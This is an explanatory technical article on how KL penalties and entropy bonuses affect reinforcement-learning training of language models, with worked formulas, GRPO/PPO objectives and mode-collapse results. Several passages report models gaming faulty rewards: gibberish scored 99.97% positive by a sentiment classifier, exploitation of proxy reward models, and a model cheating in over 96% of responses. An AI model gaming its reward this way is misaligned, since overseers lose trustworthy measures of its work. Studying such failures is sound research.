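# Whether KL penalties and entropy bonuses constrain language models trained by reinforcement learning

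## The two terms and what it means for them to constrain a model

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the method's large-scale use on language models to 2022, when OpenAI used it to make its InstructGPT models follow human preferences. The training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, later showed that the method can also improve mathematical reasoning.

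Many training pipelines add two terms to the reward. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model drifts from a reference model, which is a frozen copy, usually of the model training began from. An entropy bonus raises the reward slightly when the model's choices stay varied. Engineers include these terms to limit the changes that the reward alone would cause in the model, but published evidence conflicts on whether they succeed. Similar KL coefficients have made no visible difference in some runs and have stopped the model from learning altogether in others.

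### The training loop

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software draws one. The model is therefore a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Yang and colleagues describe this process in terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and appending that token gives the next state. The only randomness comes from sampling tokens from the policy. The reward is usually zero at every step until the end of the response.

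A reward model is a second neural network, trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the response, for instance by comparing its final answer with the known solution. The program typically returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A prompt's pass rate is the probability that one sampled response passes the check.

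Suppose the software samples eight responses to one prompt and the checker accepts two. Training converts the raw scores of 1 and 0 into advantages, which measure how much better a response scored than some baseline. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that subtracting a baseline makes the estimated gradient less noisy and leaves it correct on average. Earlier methods trained a separate network, often as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead subtracts the mean reward of the group of responses and divides by the group's standard deviation. With two correct responses out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The optimiser then takes a gradient step that raises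 the log-probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers it for the wrong ones, in proportion to their advantages. The loop then repeats with new responses.

If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. The reward then contributes nothing to the step, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still contribute. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed such groups from their batches because these groups increase the relative weight of the two terms, which may make training less stable.

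### KL divergence and entropy in numbers

KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a single choice of next token $a$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

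where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's own probabilities are, with no reference model involved:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log \pi(a)$$

Take a vocabulary of three tokens and two policies that have moved away from the same reference model.

| | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
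| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.030 | 0 |
| Sharpened policy | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.613 | 0.203 |
| Reordered policy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.030 | 0.275 |

For the sharpened policy, the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.50) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20), or 0.376 − 0.104 − 0.069 = 0.203. Its entropy is well below the reference model's. Entropy over three tokens ranges from zero, when one token is certain, to ln 3 (about 1.099), when all are equally likely. The reordered policy swaps the probabilities of "yes" and "maybe". Its KL divergence is larger than the sharpened policy's, but its entropy is the same as the reference model's, so an entropy bonus would have done nothing to prevent the swap.

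Expanding the logarithm shows how the two quantities relate:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-H(\pi)-\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$$

Subtracting a KL penalty therefore adds an entropy bonus of the same strength and also favours tokens to which the reference model assigns high probability.

The KL divergence averages over what the policy writes, so it typically rises much less when the policy drops a token the reference model uses than when it favors one the reference model almost never uses. Removing "maybe" and rescaling the other two tokens produces a divergence of only 0.223 nats, although the reference model chose "maybe" a fifth of the time. Putting half the probability on a token to which the reference model gives one chance in a million produces more than 6 nats. The divergence also adds up along a response, so a hundred tokens at 0.203 nats each make about 20 nats.

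### The objective

*DeepSeekMath* writes the GRPO objective with clipping and a KL penalty, and He and colleagues write a variant with an entropy bonus. Put together, the quantity that training maximises is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname*{mean}_{i\,\le\,G}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{t\,\le\,|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}+\alpha H_{i,t}\Big\}\right]$$

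- $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over prompts and sampled groups. The inner mean runs over the tokens of a response, the outer one over the responses in a group.
- $G$ is the number of responses in a group, $o_i$ is the $i$-th response and $|o_i|$ its length in tokens.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ in response $i$, divided by its probability when the software sampled it.
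- $A_i$ is the response's advantage, which all its tokens share.
- $\varepsilon$ sets how far $\rho$ may move before clipping takes effect; 0.2 is a common value.
- $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence at that token, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is the price of one nat.
- $H_{i,t}$ is the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities at that position, and $\alpha$ is the entropy coefficient.

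Clipping comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed PPO so that an optimiser could safely take several gradient steps on one batch of samples. Suppose a token had probability 0.30 when it was sampled. If its response has a positive advantage, the token stops contributing to the reward part of the gradient once its probability rises above 0.36, because a further increase no longer improves the objective. If the advantage is negative, the token stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.24. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the full gradient still applies and pushes it back.

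Clipping is a weaker constraint than it may sound. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that it limits the incentive to move the policy but doesn't bound the ratio or the KL divergence. Because tokens share the same weights, updates for some tokens can push another token's probability past its cut-off. Clipping also compares the policy with the one that sampled the responses, which is renewed every round, whereas the KL penalty compares it with a fixed reference. Clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling, when every ratio equals 1. In on-policy training, every step is like this because the responses always come from the current policy, so clipping matters only in off-policy training, where they come from an earlier version. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, so clipping had no effect there.

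The KL term has changed place over the years. PPO pipelines for language models usually subtract it from the reward at each token, so that it passes through the advantage calculation along with everything else. GRPO puts it directly into the loss, a difference that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also singles out. *DeepSeekMath* made the move to keep the advantages simple, and it estimated the divergence from the sampled token alone, as

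$$D=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1$$

For the sharpened policy above, this gives 0.095 when the sample is "yes", 0.307 for "no" and 1.614 for "maybe". The average of these values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is 0.203, which is the true divergence. However, a correct average does not guarantee a correct gradient, which training uses to update the weights.

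### What the terms were for

The KL penalty entered sequence generation through music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. Its tunes wandered, and 63% of its notes were in excessively repeated passages. They wanted to correct this with rewards for obeying rules of music theory, but they did not trust the rules to capture everything that makes a melody good. So they kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised divergence from it. Excessive repetition fell almost to zero. When a comparison model was trained on the rules alone, the original network gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for notes picked at random from the 38 possible actions. Jaques and colleagues welcomed the entropy part of the penalty as a by-product, because it kept the output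 diverse.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to GPT-2, using a reward model trained on human judgements. The penalty served as an entropy bonus and kept the policy within the range where the reward model's scores were meaningful. In tasks where people judged only style, it was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the first two reasons again for a model that summarises Reddit posts. The second reason matters because a reward model is trained on a limited range of text, and outside that range a high score may be an error that the policy has learned to exploit.

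The entropy bonus is older than the KL penalty and addresses a different problem. Early in training, a policy can put so much probability on a mediocre solution that it never samples a better one, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which trained agents to play Atari games, added entropy to the objective to discourage this premature convergence and credited the technique to Williams and Peng (1991). Schulman and colleagues included the same bonus as an option in PPO.

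A KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, but the bonus alone was not enough to keep the text coherent when Ziegler and colleagues tried it. They first trained a small model to write positive continuations, with a sentiment classifier as the reward and no KL penalty. The model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Adding an entropy bonus gave different gibberish with the same score, because the bonus rewards variety and nonsense can be varied too.

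An accident in the same project showed that the KL penalty preserved natural language without constraining its content. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward overnight, but the penalty still pulled the model towards natural language. By the time anyone noticed, the model was writing fluent, sexually explicit text in response to any prompt. Human labellers had been told to rate such text very low, so the reversed reward favoured it.

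### A price and a budget

A constraint in the strict sense means maximising the reward while keeping the KL divergence below a fixed limit. A penalty instead subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward, so any amount of drift is allowed if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty. Suppose that in the three-token example "yes" has a reward of 1 and the other tokens have a reward of 0. Moving from the reference model to the sharpened policy then raises the average reward by 0.30 and the KL divergence by 0.203 nats. With a coefficient of 0.04 per nat, the penalty is 0.008, far less than the gain in reward. The penalty outweighs the gain only if the coefficient is above about 1.48, and doubling the reward would double that threshold. A limit of 0.1 nats would rule out the move whatever the reward.

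Schulman and colleagues discussed this choice in connection with PPO's predecessor, which used a hard limit on the KL divergence of each update. The theory behind it suggested a penalty, but they considered it hard to find one β that works across different problems, or even throughout a single one. They therefore tried a β that doubles when an update's divergence is more than 1.5 times a target and halves when it is less than the target divided by 1.5. Their results support the concern only mildly. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, fixed values of β from 0.3 to 10 averaged between 0.62 and 0.72, and adaptive ones between 0.68 and 0.74. Clipping did best at 0.82, and using neither clipping nor a penalty gave −0.39. Their penalty measured drift from the previous policy, not from a frozen reference, so these results are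 only weak evidence about long-run drift.

Ziegler and colleagues ran into the problem with a frozen reference. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. They added a controller that, after each batch, raises β if the measured divergence is above a target and lowers it if it is below, by at most 2% at a time. The penalty then acts as an approximate limit on the divergence. For the positive-sentiment task, they set the target at 10 nats over 24 tokens, or about 0.42 nats per token, roughly twice the divergence of the sharpened policy above. For summaries, they kept β fixed, using values of 0.1 and 0.03.

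*DeepSeekMath* also used a fixed KL coefficient, β = 0.04. Such coefficients are directly comparable only when the rewards are on the same scale. GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation before weighing it against the penalty. For a group with two correct responses out of eight, this makes the reward's effect 2.3 times as strong, so a β of 0.04 is equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.017 on the original reward scale.

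### Three tests

An optimiser follows the gradient of the total objective, which is the reward's gradient, minus β times the gradient of the KL divergence, plus α times the gradient of the entropy. The software adds these together before updating any weights, so the KL and entropy terms can only shift the total gradient and cannot rule anything out. Whether they shift it enough to "constrain" the model can mean three different things, each of which needs different evidence.

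One way a term can constrain a model is by moving the optimum, so that the policy with the highest possible score under the full objective differs noticeably from the best policy without the term. Mathematical analysis can often determine whether this happens. But the optimum is where training would end if it ran long enough, and real training may stop well short of it. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best attainable trade-off between reward and drift in their sentiment task, and their policies were still clearly below it after two million samples. More training closed most of the gap.

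In another sense, a term constrains a model if its gradient, as the code computes it, points in the intended direction and is not negligible next to the reward's gradient. This effect can vary during training. When the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero, so the penalty cannot slow the first step. It pulls the policy back only after some drift. An entropy bonus has an effect from the first step, unless the policy is already deterministic or uniform.

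The most direct test is to train with the coefficient at its usual value and again with it at zero, then compare the resulting policies. The term constrains the model if the policies differ measurably. Each setting needs several runs, given how much Ziegler and colleagues' runs varied between seeds at the same β. The comparison also needs measures other than accuracy, since two policies can solve equally many problems while one has drifted much further from the reference model or writes far less varied answers. A difference in outcome does not, however, show that the term worked as intended. For example, a KL penalty that merely slows learning will leave the policy closer to the reference model at any given step, but so would a lower learning rate.

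## How far a KL penalty can move the best policy when answers are simply right or wrong

When the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, a short calculation gives the exact policy that scores best under a KL penalty. With coefficients between 0.001 and 0.04, which many reasoning runs use, that policy solves practically every prompt that the reference model ever solves. Even where the penalty barely limits the best policy's accuracy, it can still affect training, because it favors some correct responses over others and discourages any drift from the reference model beyond what accuracy requires.

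### The optimal policy

Write $R(y)$ for the reward of a complete response $y$. For one prompt, the objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm merges the two sums:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

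This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators don't add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term of $J$ is now a constant. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the one best policy. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference". In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) concludes more broadly from the identity that training with a KL penalty amounts to matching a target distribution determined by β.

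In the three-token example, the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, and only "yes" earns a reward. With β = 0.72, the optimal policy gives "yes" 0.80, "no" 0.12 and "maybe" 0.08, which keeps the reference model's 3:2 ratio between the two unrewarded tokens. The sharpened policy also gave "yes" 0.80 but changed that ratio to 3:1, so its KL divergence from the reference model was 0.203 nats, when 0.193 would have been enough to earn the same reward. At β = 1.48, the penalty on the sharpened policy cancels its gain in reward, but the optimal policy still gives "yes" a probability of 0.66. No finite coefficient keeps the optimal policy at the reference model unless all responses earn the same reward.

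The reward $R$ and the KL coefficient $\beta$ enter the formula only as the ratio $R/\beta$, so multiplying the reward by ten moves the optimum as far as dividing $\beta$ by ten. For example, a run that gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer at $\beta = 0.04$ has the same optimum as one that gives a reward of 1 at $\beta = 0.004$.

### Pass rates and their price

With 0/1 rewards, every correct response gains the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before the division by $Z$. Let $p_0$ be the reference model's pass rate on a prompt. Dymetman's formulas for the optimal pass rate $p^*$ and the KL divergence needed to reach it are

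$$p^*=\frac{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p_0+p_0\,e^{1/\beta}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=p^*\log\frac{p^*}{p_0}+(1-p^*)\log\frac{1-p^*}{1-p_0}$$

The first formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of correct to wrong responses. The optimal policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model solves a prompt 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. Reaching 90% means raising the odds to 9 to 1, an 81-fold increase, so $e^{1/\beta}=81$ and β ≈ 0.23.

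| KL coefficient β | Optimal pass rate | KL divergence (nats) | Penalty (β × KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.23 | 90% | 1.76 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | all but one response in 8 billion | 2.30 | 0.092 |
| 0.001 | 100%, to over 400 decimal places | 2.30 | 0.0023 |

The penalty in the last column rises and then falls because the KL divergence has a ceiling. Perfect accuracy requires only $\ln(1/p_0)$ nats, which for a 10% pass rate is ln 10, or about 2.3. Below β = 0.1 the policy has essentially reached that ceiling, and a lower coefficient just makes the same 2.3 nats cheaper. At β = 0.001 they cost 0.0023, against a gain in reward of 0.9. (A reward model's score may have no upper limit, in which case more drift can keep earning more reward.)

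The result is similar for harder prompts. If the reference model solves a prompt once in a million attempts, perfect accuracy requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. At β = 0.04, the penalty is 0.55, which is still well below the reward of 1. The optimal pass rate at this coefficient falls below one half only when the reference model succeeds less than once in about 72 billion attempts. No training run would sample a correct response to such a prompt, so the optimum there has no practical meaning.

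The same coefficient sets different target pass rates for different prompts. Dymetman calculates that an optimal pass rate of 90% requires β ≈ 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, β ≈ 0.45 if it passes 50% of the time, and an infinite β if it already passes 90% of the time. He proposes that engineers choose a target pass rate instead, estimate the reference model's pass rate by sampling from it, and calculate β from the two. This makes coefficients easier to interpret, and it also shows that common values such as 0.001 are far too small for a moderate target such as 90%.

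### Drift over a long response

Perfect accuracy requires a drift of at least 2.3 nats over a whole response, whatever its length, but real training won't necessarily find the policy that achieves this minimum. Suppose that a trained policy drifts by an average of 0.01 nats per token, an illustrative figure, and writes 10,000 tokens. The total drift is then 100 nats. At β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.1, more than forty times the penalty for the ideal policy. At β = 0.04 the penalty is 4, so the trained policy would score 1 − 4 = −3 even with perfect accuracy, while the untrained reference model would score 0.1.

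A result in Dymetman's appendix separates the useful part of this drift from the rest. Call the reference model with all its wrong responses discarded the filtered model. For any policy that is always correct,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\ln\frac{1}{p_0}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{filtered model})$$

In the example, 2.3 of the 100 nats come from the gain in accuracy. The other 97.7 come from changes in how the policy writes its correct responses, such as their wording, their length or the methods they use. Almost all of the penalty therefore falls on changes that the reward doesn't require. Some of these changes may still be side effects of learning, because all tokens share the same weights. If so, penalizing them can also slow the improvement, even though in theory the penalty barely changes the best policy.

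GRPO averages the divergence over the tokens of a response, but the response's length still matters. Every token carries the same advantage, so the averaging also divides the reward's gradient by the length. The relative weight of the reward and the penalty is therefore unchanged, so one reward for the whole response is still weighed against the sum of the divergences at all its tokens.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) builds a proof on the same sum. Its method trains without known solutions by rewarding answers that agree with the majority of the group. A model could earn that reward by giving up on reasoning and always producing the same answer. In the proof, this strategy would shift the probabilities at a constant fraction of positions, so its KL penalty would grow at least in proportion to length. Whether the penalty makes the strategy unattractive also depends on β and on the size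 of the shift at each position, and the proof specifies neither.

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) found in *Sparse but Critical* that drift was concentrated in few token positions. The team compared a 32-billion-parameter model's next-token probabilities before and after training, using the same generated text. The probabilities showed almost no change at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% after training with a different recipe, SimpleRL. The team measured drift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that cannot exceed ln 2, so these results don't translate into nats of KL. They are still compatible with the assumed average of 0.01 nats per token, which would result if 2% of positions drifted by 0.5 nats each and the rest didn't drift. The two recipes differ in clipping and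 training data as well as in the penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

For 0/1 rewards and a current pass rate of $p$, the standard deviation by which GRPO divides the reward approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group. The reward's weight relative to the penalty is therefore multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This factor is 2 at a pass rate of 50%, 3.3 at 10% and about 10 at 99%. It is never below 2, so GRPO's division always makes a given β weaker than it would be against the raw reward.

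Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the consequence for the optimum. He left out clipping and assumed that each round of training finds the best possible policy, given advantages calculated from the previous round's pass rate. In terms of odds, and without a small constant that prevents division by zero, the pass rate after round $n$ is

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right)$$

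Starting from a pass rate of 10% with β = 1, this formula gives 76% after the first round, 53% after the second and 45% after the third, where it settles. Without the division, the same coefficient would give 23%. With β = 0.23, the optimum for the raw reward is a 90% pass rate, but with the division, the first round already leaves only about four or five wrong responses in a million. Mroueh proved that the pass rate at which the process settles is always higher than the reference model's.

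The factor of 10 at a 99% pass rate applies only to large groups. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the most uneven split is seven to one, which gives a standard deviation of 0.33, so the factor can be at most about 3. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same figure for groups of eight and up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128.

Most groups at that pass rate are unanimous and so provide no reward signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with 0/1 rewards the size of GRPO's update for a prompt is proportional to the group's standard deviation. The probability of a unanimous group of size $G$ is

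$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

In a group of eight answers, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is under 1% at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 10% and 92% at 99%. Bay and Yearick put the share of such unanimous groups at 44% across Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. Their analysis leaves out the KL penalty, but on a prompt with a 99% pass rate, there would be no reward gradient to counter the penalty in 92% of groups.

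Even so, the reward outweighs the penalty on average. At a 99% pass rate, Bay and Yearick's formula gives an average upward push on the log-odds of success of 0.026 over all groups of eight, including the unanimous ones. If the policy started at a 10% pass rate and drifted only as far as it had to, the KL penalty at β = 0.04 pulls the other way by 0.0027, about a tenth as much. Extra drift of the kind described above strengthens this pull, so the two may be much closer in a real run.

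### Choosing among correct answers

Without a penalty, every policy that is always correct scores 1, whether it gives only one correct solution or every correct solution the reference model can produce. Adding even a tiny KL penalty gives higher scores to the always-correct policies that are closer to the reference model. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the filtered model, which Dymetman shows to be the fully correct distribution closest to the reference model.

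The KL penalty favors the filtered model over other policies that always answer correctly, but this preference is weak in practice. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer a probability of 9% and another 1%, and everything else it writes is wrong. The filtered model then gives them 90% and 10%, and its KL divergence from the reference is 2.303 nats. A policy that always gives the more common answer has a divergence of 2.408 nats. The difference in the objective is about 0.0001 at β = 0.001 and about 0.004 at β = 0.04. By comparison, at a 50% pass rate, the share of correct answers in a group of eight has a standard deviation of about 0.18.

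Training can also work against the tie-break. Consider a simplified policy with one adjustable score, or logit, for each complete response. An ordinary gradient step on the average reward changes each logit in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 9% and 1%, and the average reward is 0.1. The gradient is 0.081 for the first answer's logit and 0.009 for the second's, so the step increases the ratio between their probabilities, whereas the optimum under the KL penalty would keep it at 9:1.

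The result also depends on the type of gradient. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, analysed the same simplified policy with natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the weights. With exact natural gradients and a start at the reference model, the probabilities of all correct answers change by the same factor, so their ratios stay fixed. Sampling noise can still disturb the ratios, and each step removes only a fraction of the disturbance, equal to the learning rate times the KL coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.001, halving an imbalance takes about 700 steps at a learning rate of 1 and about 7,000 at a learning rate of 0.1.

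### When training collapses onto one answer

Dymetman tested the tie-break on a model small enough that everything can be calculated exactly. It generates three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens, so 27 sequences are possible, and the checker accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. The reference model passes about 35% of the time. The policy in the main experiment is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. It cannot use the first token when choosing the third, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model.

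Starting from the reference model, Dymetman ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent for each of a range of KL coefficients β. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of those sequences, and at β = 0.01, it put 99.6% on that sequence. Entropy fell from about 3.1 nats to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. He repeated the experiment with eight random reference models and found the same pattern, although the mean entropy at β = 0.02 was somewhat higher, at 0.23 nats.

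Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the policy's limited form. At a small β, any gain in accuracy outweighs closeness to the reference model, and the most accurate policies a bigram model can express are narrow. This explains only part of the fall, because a bigram model that always copies the previous token is always correct and can still spread its probability over three sequences, for an entropy of up to ln 3, or about 1.10. The KL penalty favours that spread over any one of the three sequences alone. The further drop to 0.04 must therefore come from the optimisation, which failed to find a better policy that the bigram model could express.

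A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Dymetman gave the policy full memory of the earlier tokens, so it could represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed when β was small. Early in training, the steep gradient towards accuracy made it settle on a single answer before the weak incentive for variety had any effect. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the outcome depends on the course of training as well as on the final β.

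Dymetman also looked for bigram policies that resemble the filtered model more closely. The closest match by one measure passed the checker only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference model. A policy this limited can't both match the filtered model closely and be highly accurate, so the example doesn't show that a different objective would achieve both.

### Is the objective itself to blame?

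GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the loss of variety is already present in the optimum. Their argument starts from the ratio of two responses' probabilities under the optimal policy:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the rewards differ, a small β magnifies the difference. At β = 0.001, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model, one that scores 0.1 higher becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A larger β can reverse the preference when the reference model favours the lower-scoring response. In one simulation, the reference model favoured a response worth 0.75 over one worth 1.0. According to the formula, the preference switches at β ≈ 0.13, which agreed with the optimised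 policies.

If the rewards are equal, as they are for two correct answers under a 0/1 checker, the second term is zero and β drops out. The optimal policy then keeps the reference model's ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so lowering β cannot make a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent one. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability. By that definition, an optimum that preserves a 99:1 ratio has collapsed, even though it keeps all the diversity the reference model had among correct answers.

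A difference in definition also explains the apparent contradiction with *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which presents a proof that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse. The proof shows that the optimum gives every response a probability above zero, but a response with probability $10^{-43}$ meets that condition and would never be sampled in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, across coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03 and several seeds. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured. Under the formula, the best policy keeps the original model's ratio between the two numbers, which would explain a bias towards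 1 but not the loss of one number. As in Dymetman's experiments, the extra loss of variety came from training.

Their remedy changes the target by giving each correct response a bonus of β times the log of the ratio of the most likely correct response's reference probability to its own. All correct responses are then equally probable under the optimal policy. Many of the runs with this bonus produced 1 and 2 about equally often and were just as accurate. The bonus is useful when the goal is uniform variety, but it rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model's preferences, which an ordinary KL penalty is meant to preserve.

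An entropy bonus also changes the ratio between correct answers. With both terms in the objective, GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\alpha)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta+\alpha}\right)$$

where α is the entropy coefficient. If α equals β, a 9:1 ratio between two correct answers becomes 3:1. The bonus flattens the ratios among wrong responses in the same way.

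Researchers disagree about which part of the objective to change. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) criticises the usual direction of the KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own responses, as "mode-seeking" and proposes other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues respond that the mode-seeking intuition comes from models too simple to fit the target, and that reversing the direction leaves the ratio between equally rewarded answers unchanged at the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning. The two-number experiment fits this explanation best, because the runs lost variety that their KL-penalised optimum would have kept.

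The small experiments probably overstate the risk that a policy collapses onto a single response, but the risk that it collapses onto a single method remains. Their answers are only a few tokens long, so always giving the same one incurs little penalty. By contrast, a typical response of 10,000 tokens has a log-probability of about −3,000 if the reference model's entropy averages 0.3 nats per token. A policy that always recited that response word for word would incur a penalty of 3 even at β = 0.001, three times the entire reward. The penalty for always using the same method is far smaller. If a tenth of the reference model's correct responses use a certain method, using it every time adds only 2.3 nats, or a penalty of 0.0023 at the same coefficient, and the policy can still vary the wording as much as before.

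## Whether the KL penalty stops a model from exploiting a faulty reward

A KL penalty can limit how much a model exploits a faulty reward, but it does not correct the fault. With reward models trained on human judgements, the penalty has had much the same effect as stopping training early. When a program computed the reward instead, one model still cheated in more than 96% of its responses at KL coefficients of up to 0.01.

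### Learned reward models

To measure exploitation, researchers need the true reward as well as the faulty one, but human judgements are too expensive to collect throughout a training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and trained policies on the proxies' scores. They then scored the policies' responses with the gold model, and these scores served as the true reward.

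As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score in the reinforcement learning runs followed

$$d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each proxy. The curve peaks where $\ln d=a/b-1$, so a proxy with a smaller $b$ can withstand more drift before the true reward starts to fall. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks.

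Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the coefficient, policies trained with a penalty reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the curve of gold score against KL divergence did not measurably change. A larger coefficient only made a run settle at a lower KL divergence on the same curve. They compared this to early stopping and warned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings. The result fits the mathematics, because the penalty favours policies that earn proxy reward with little drift, even when that reward comes from the proxy's errors.

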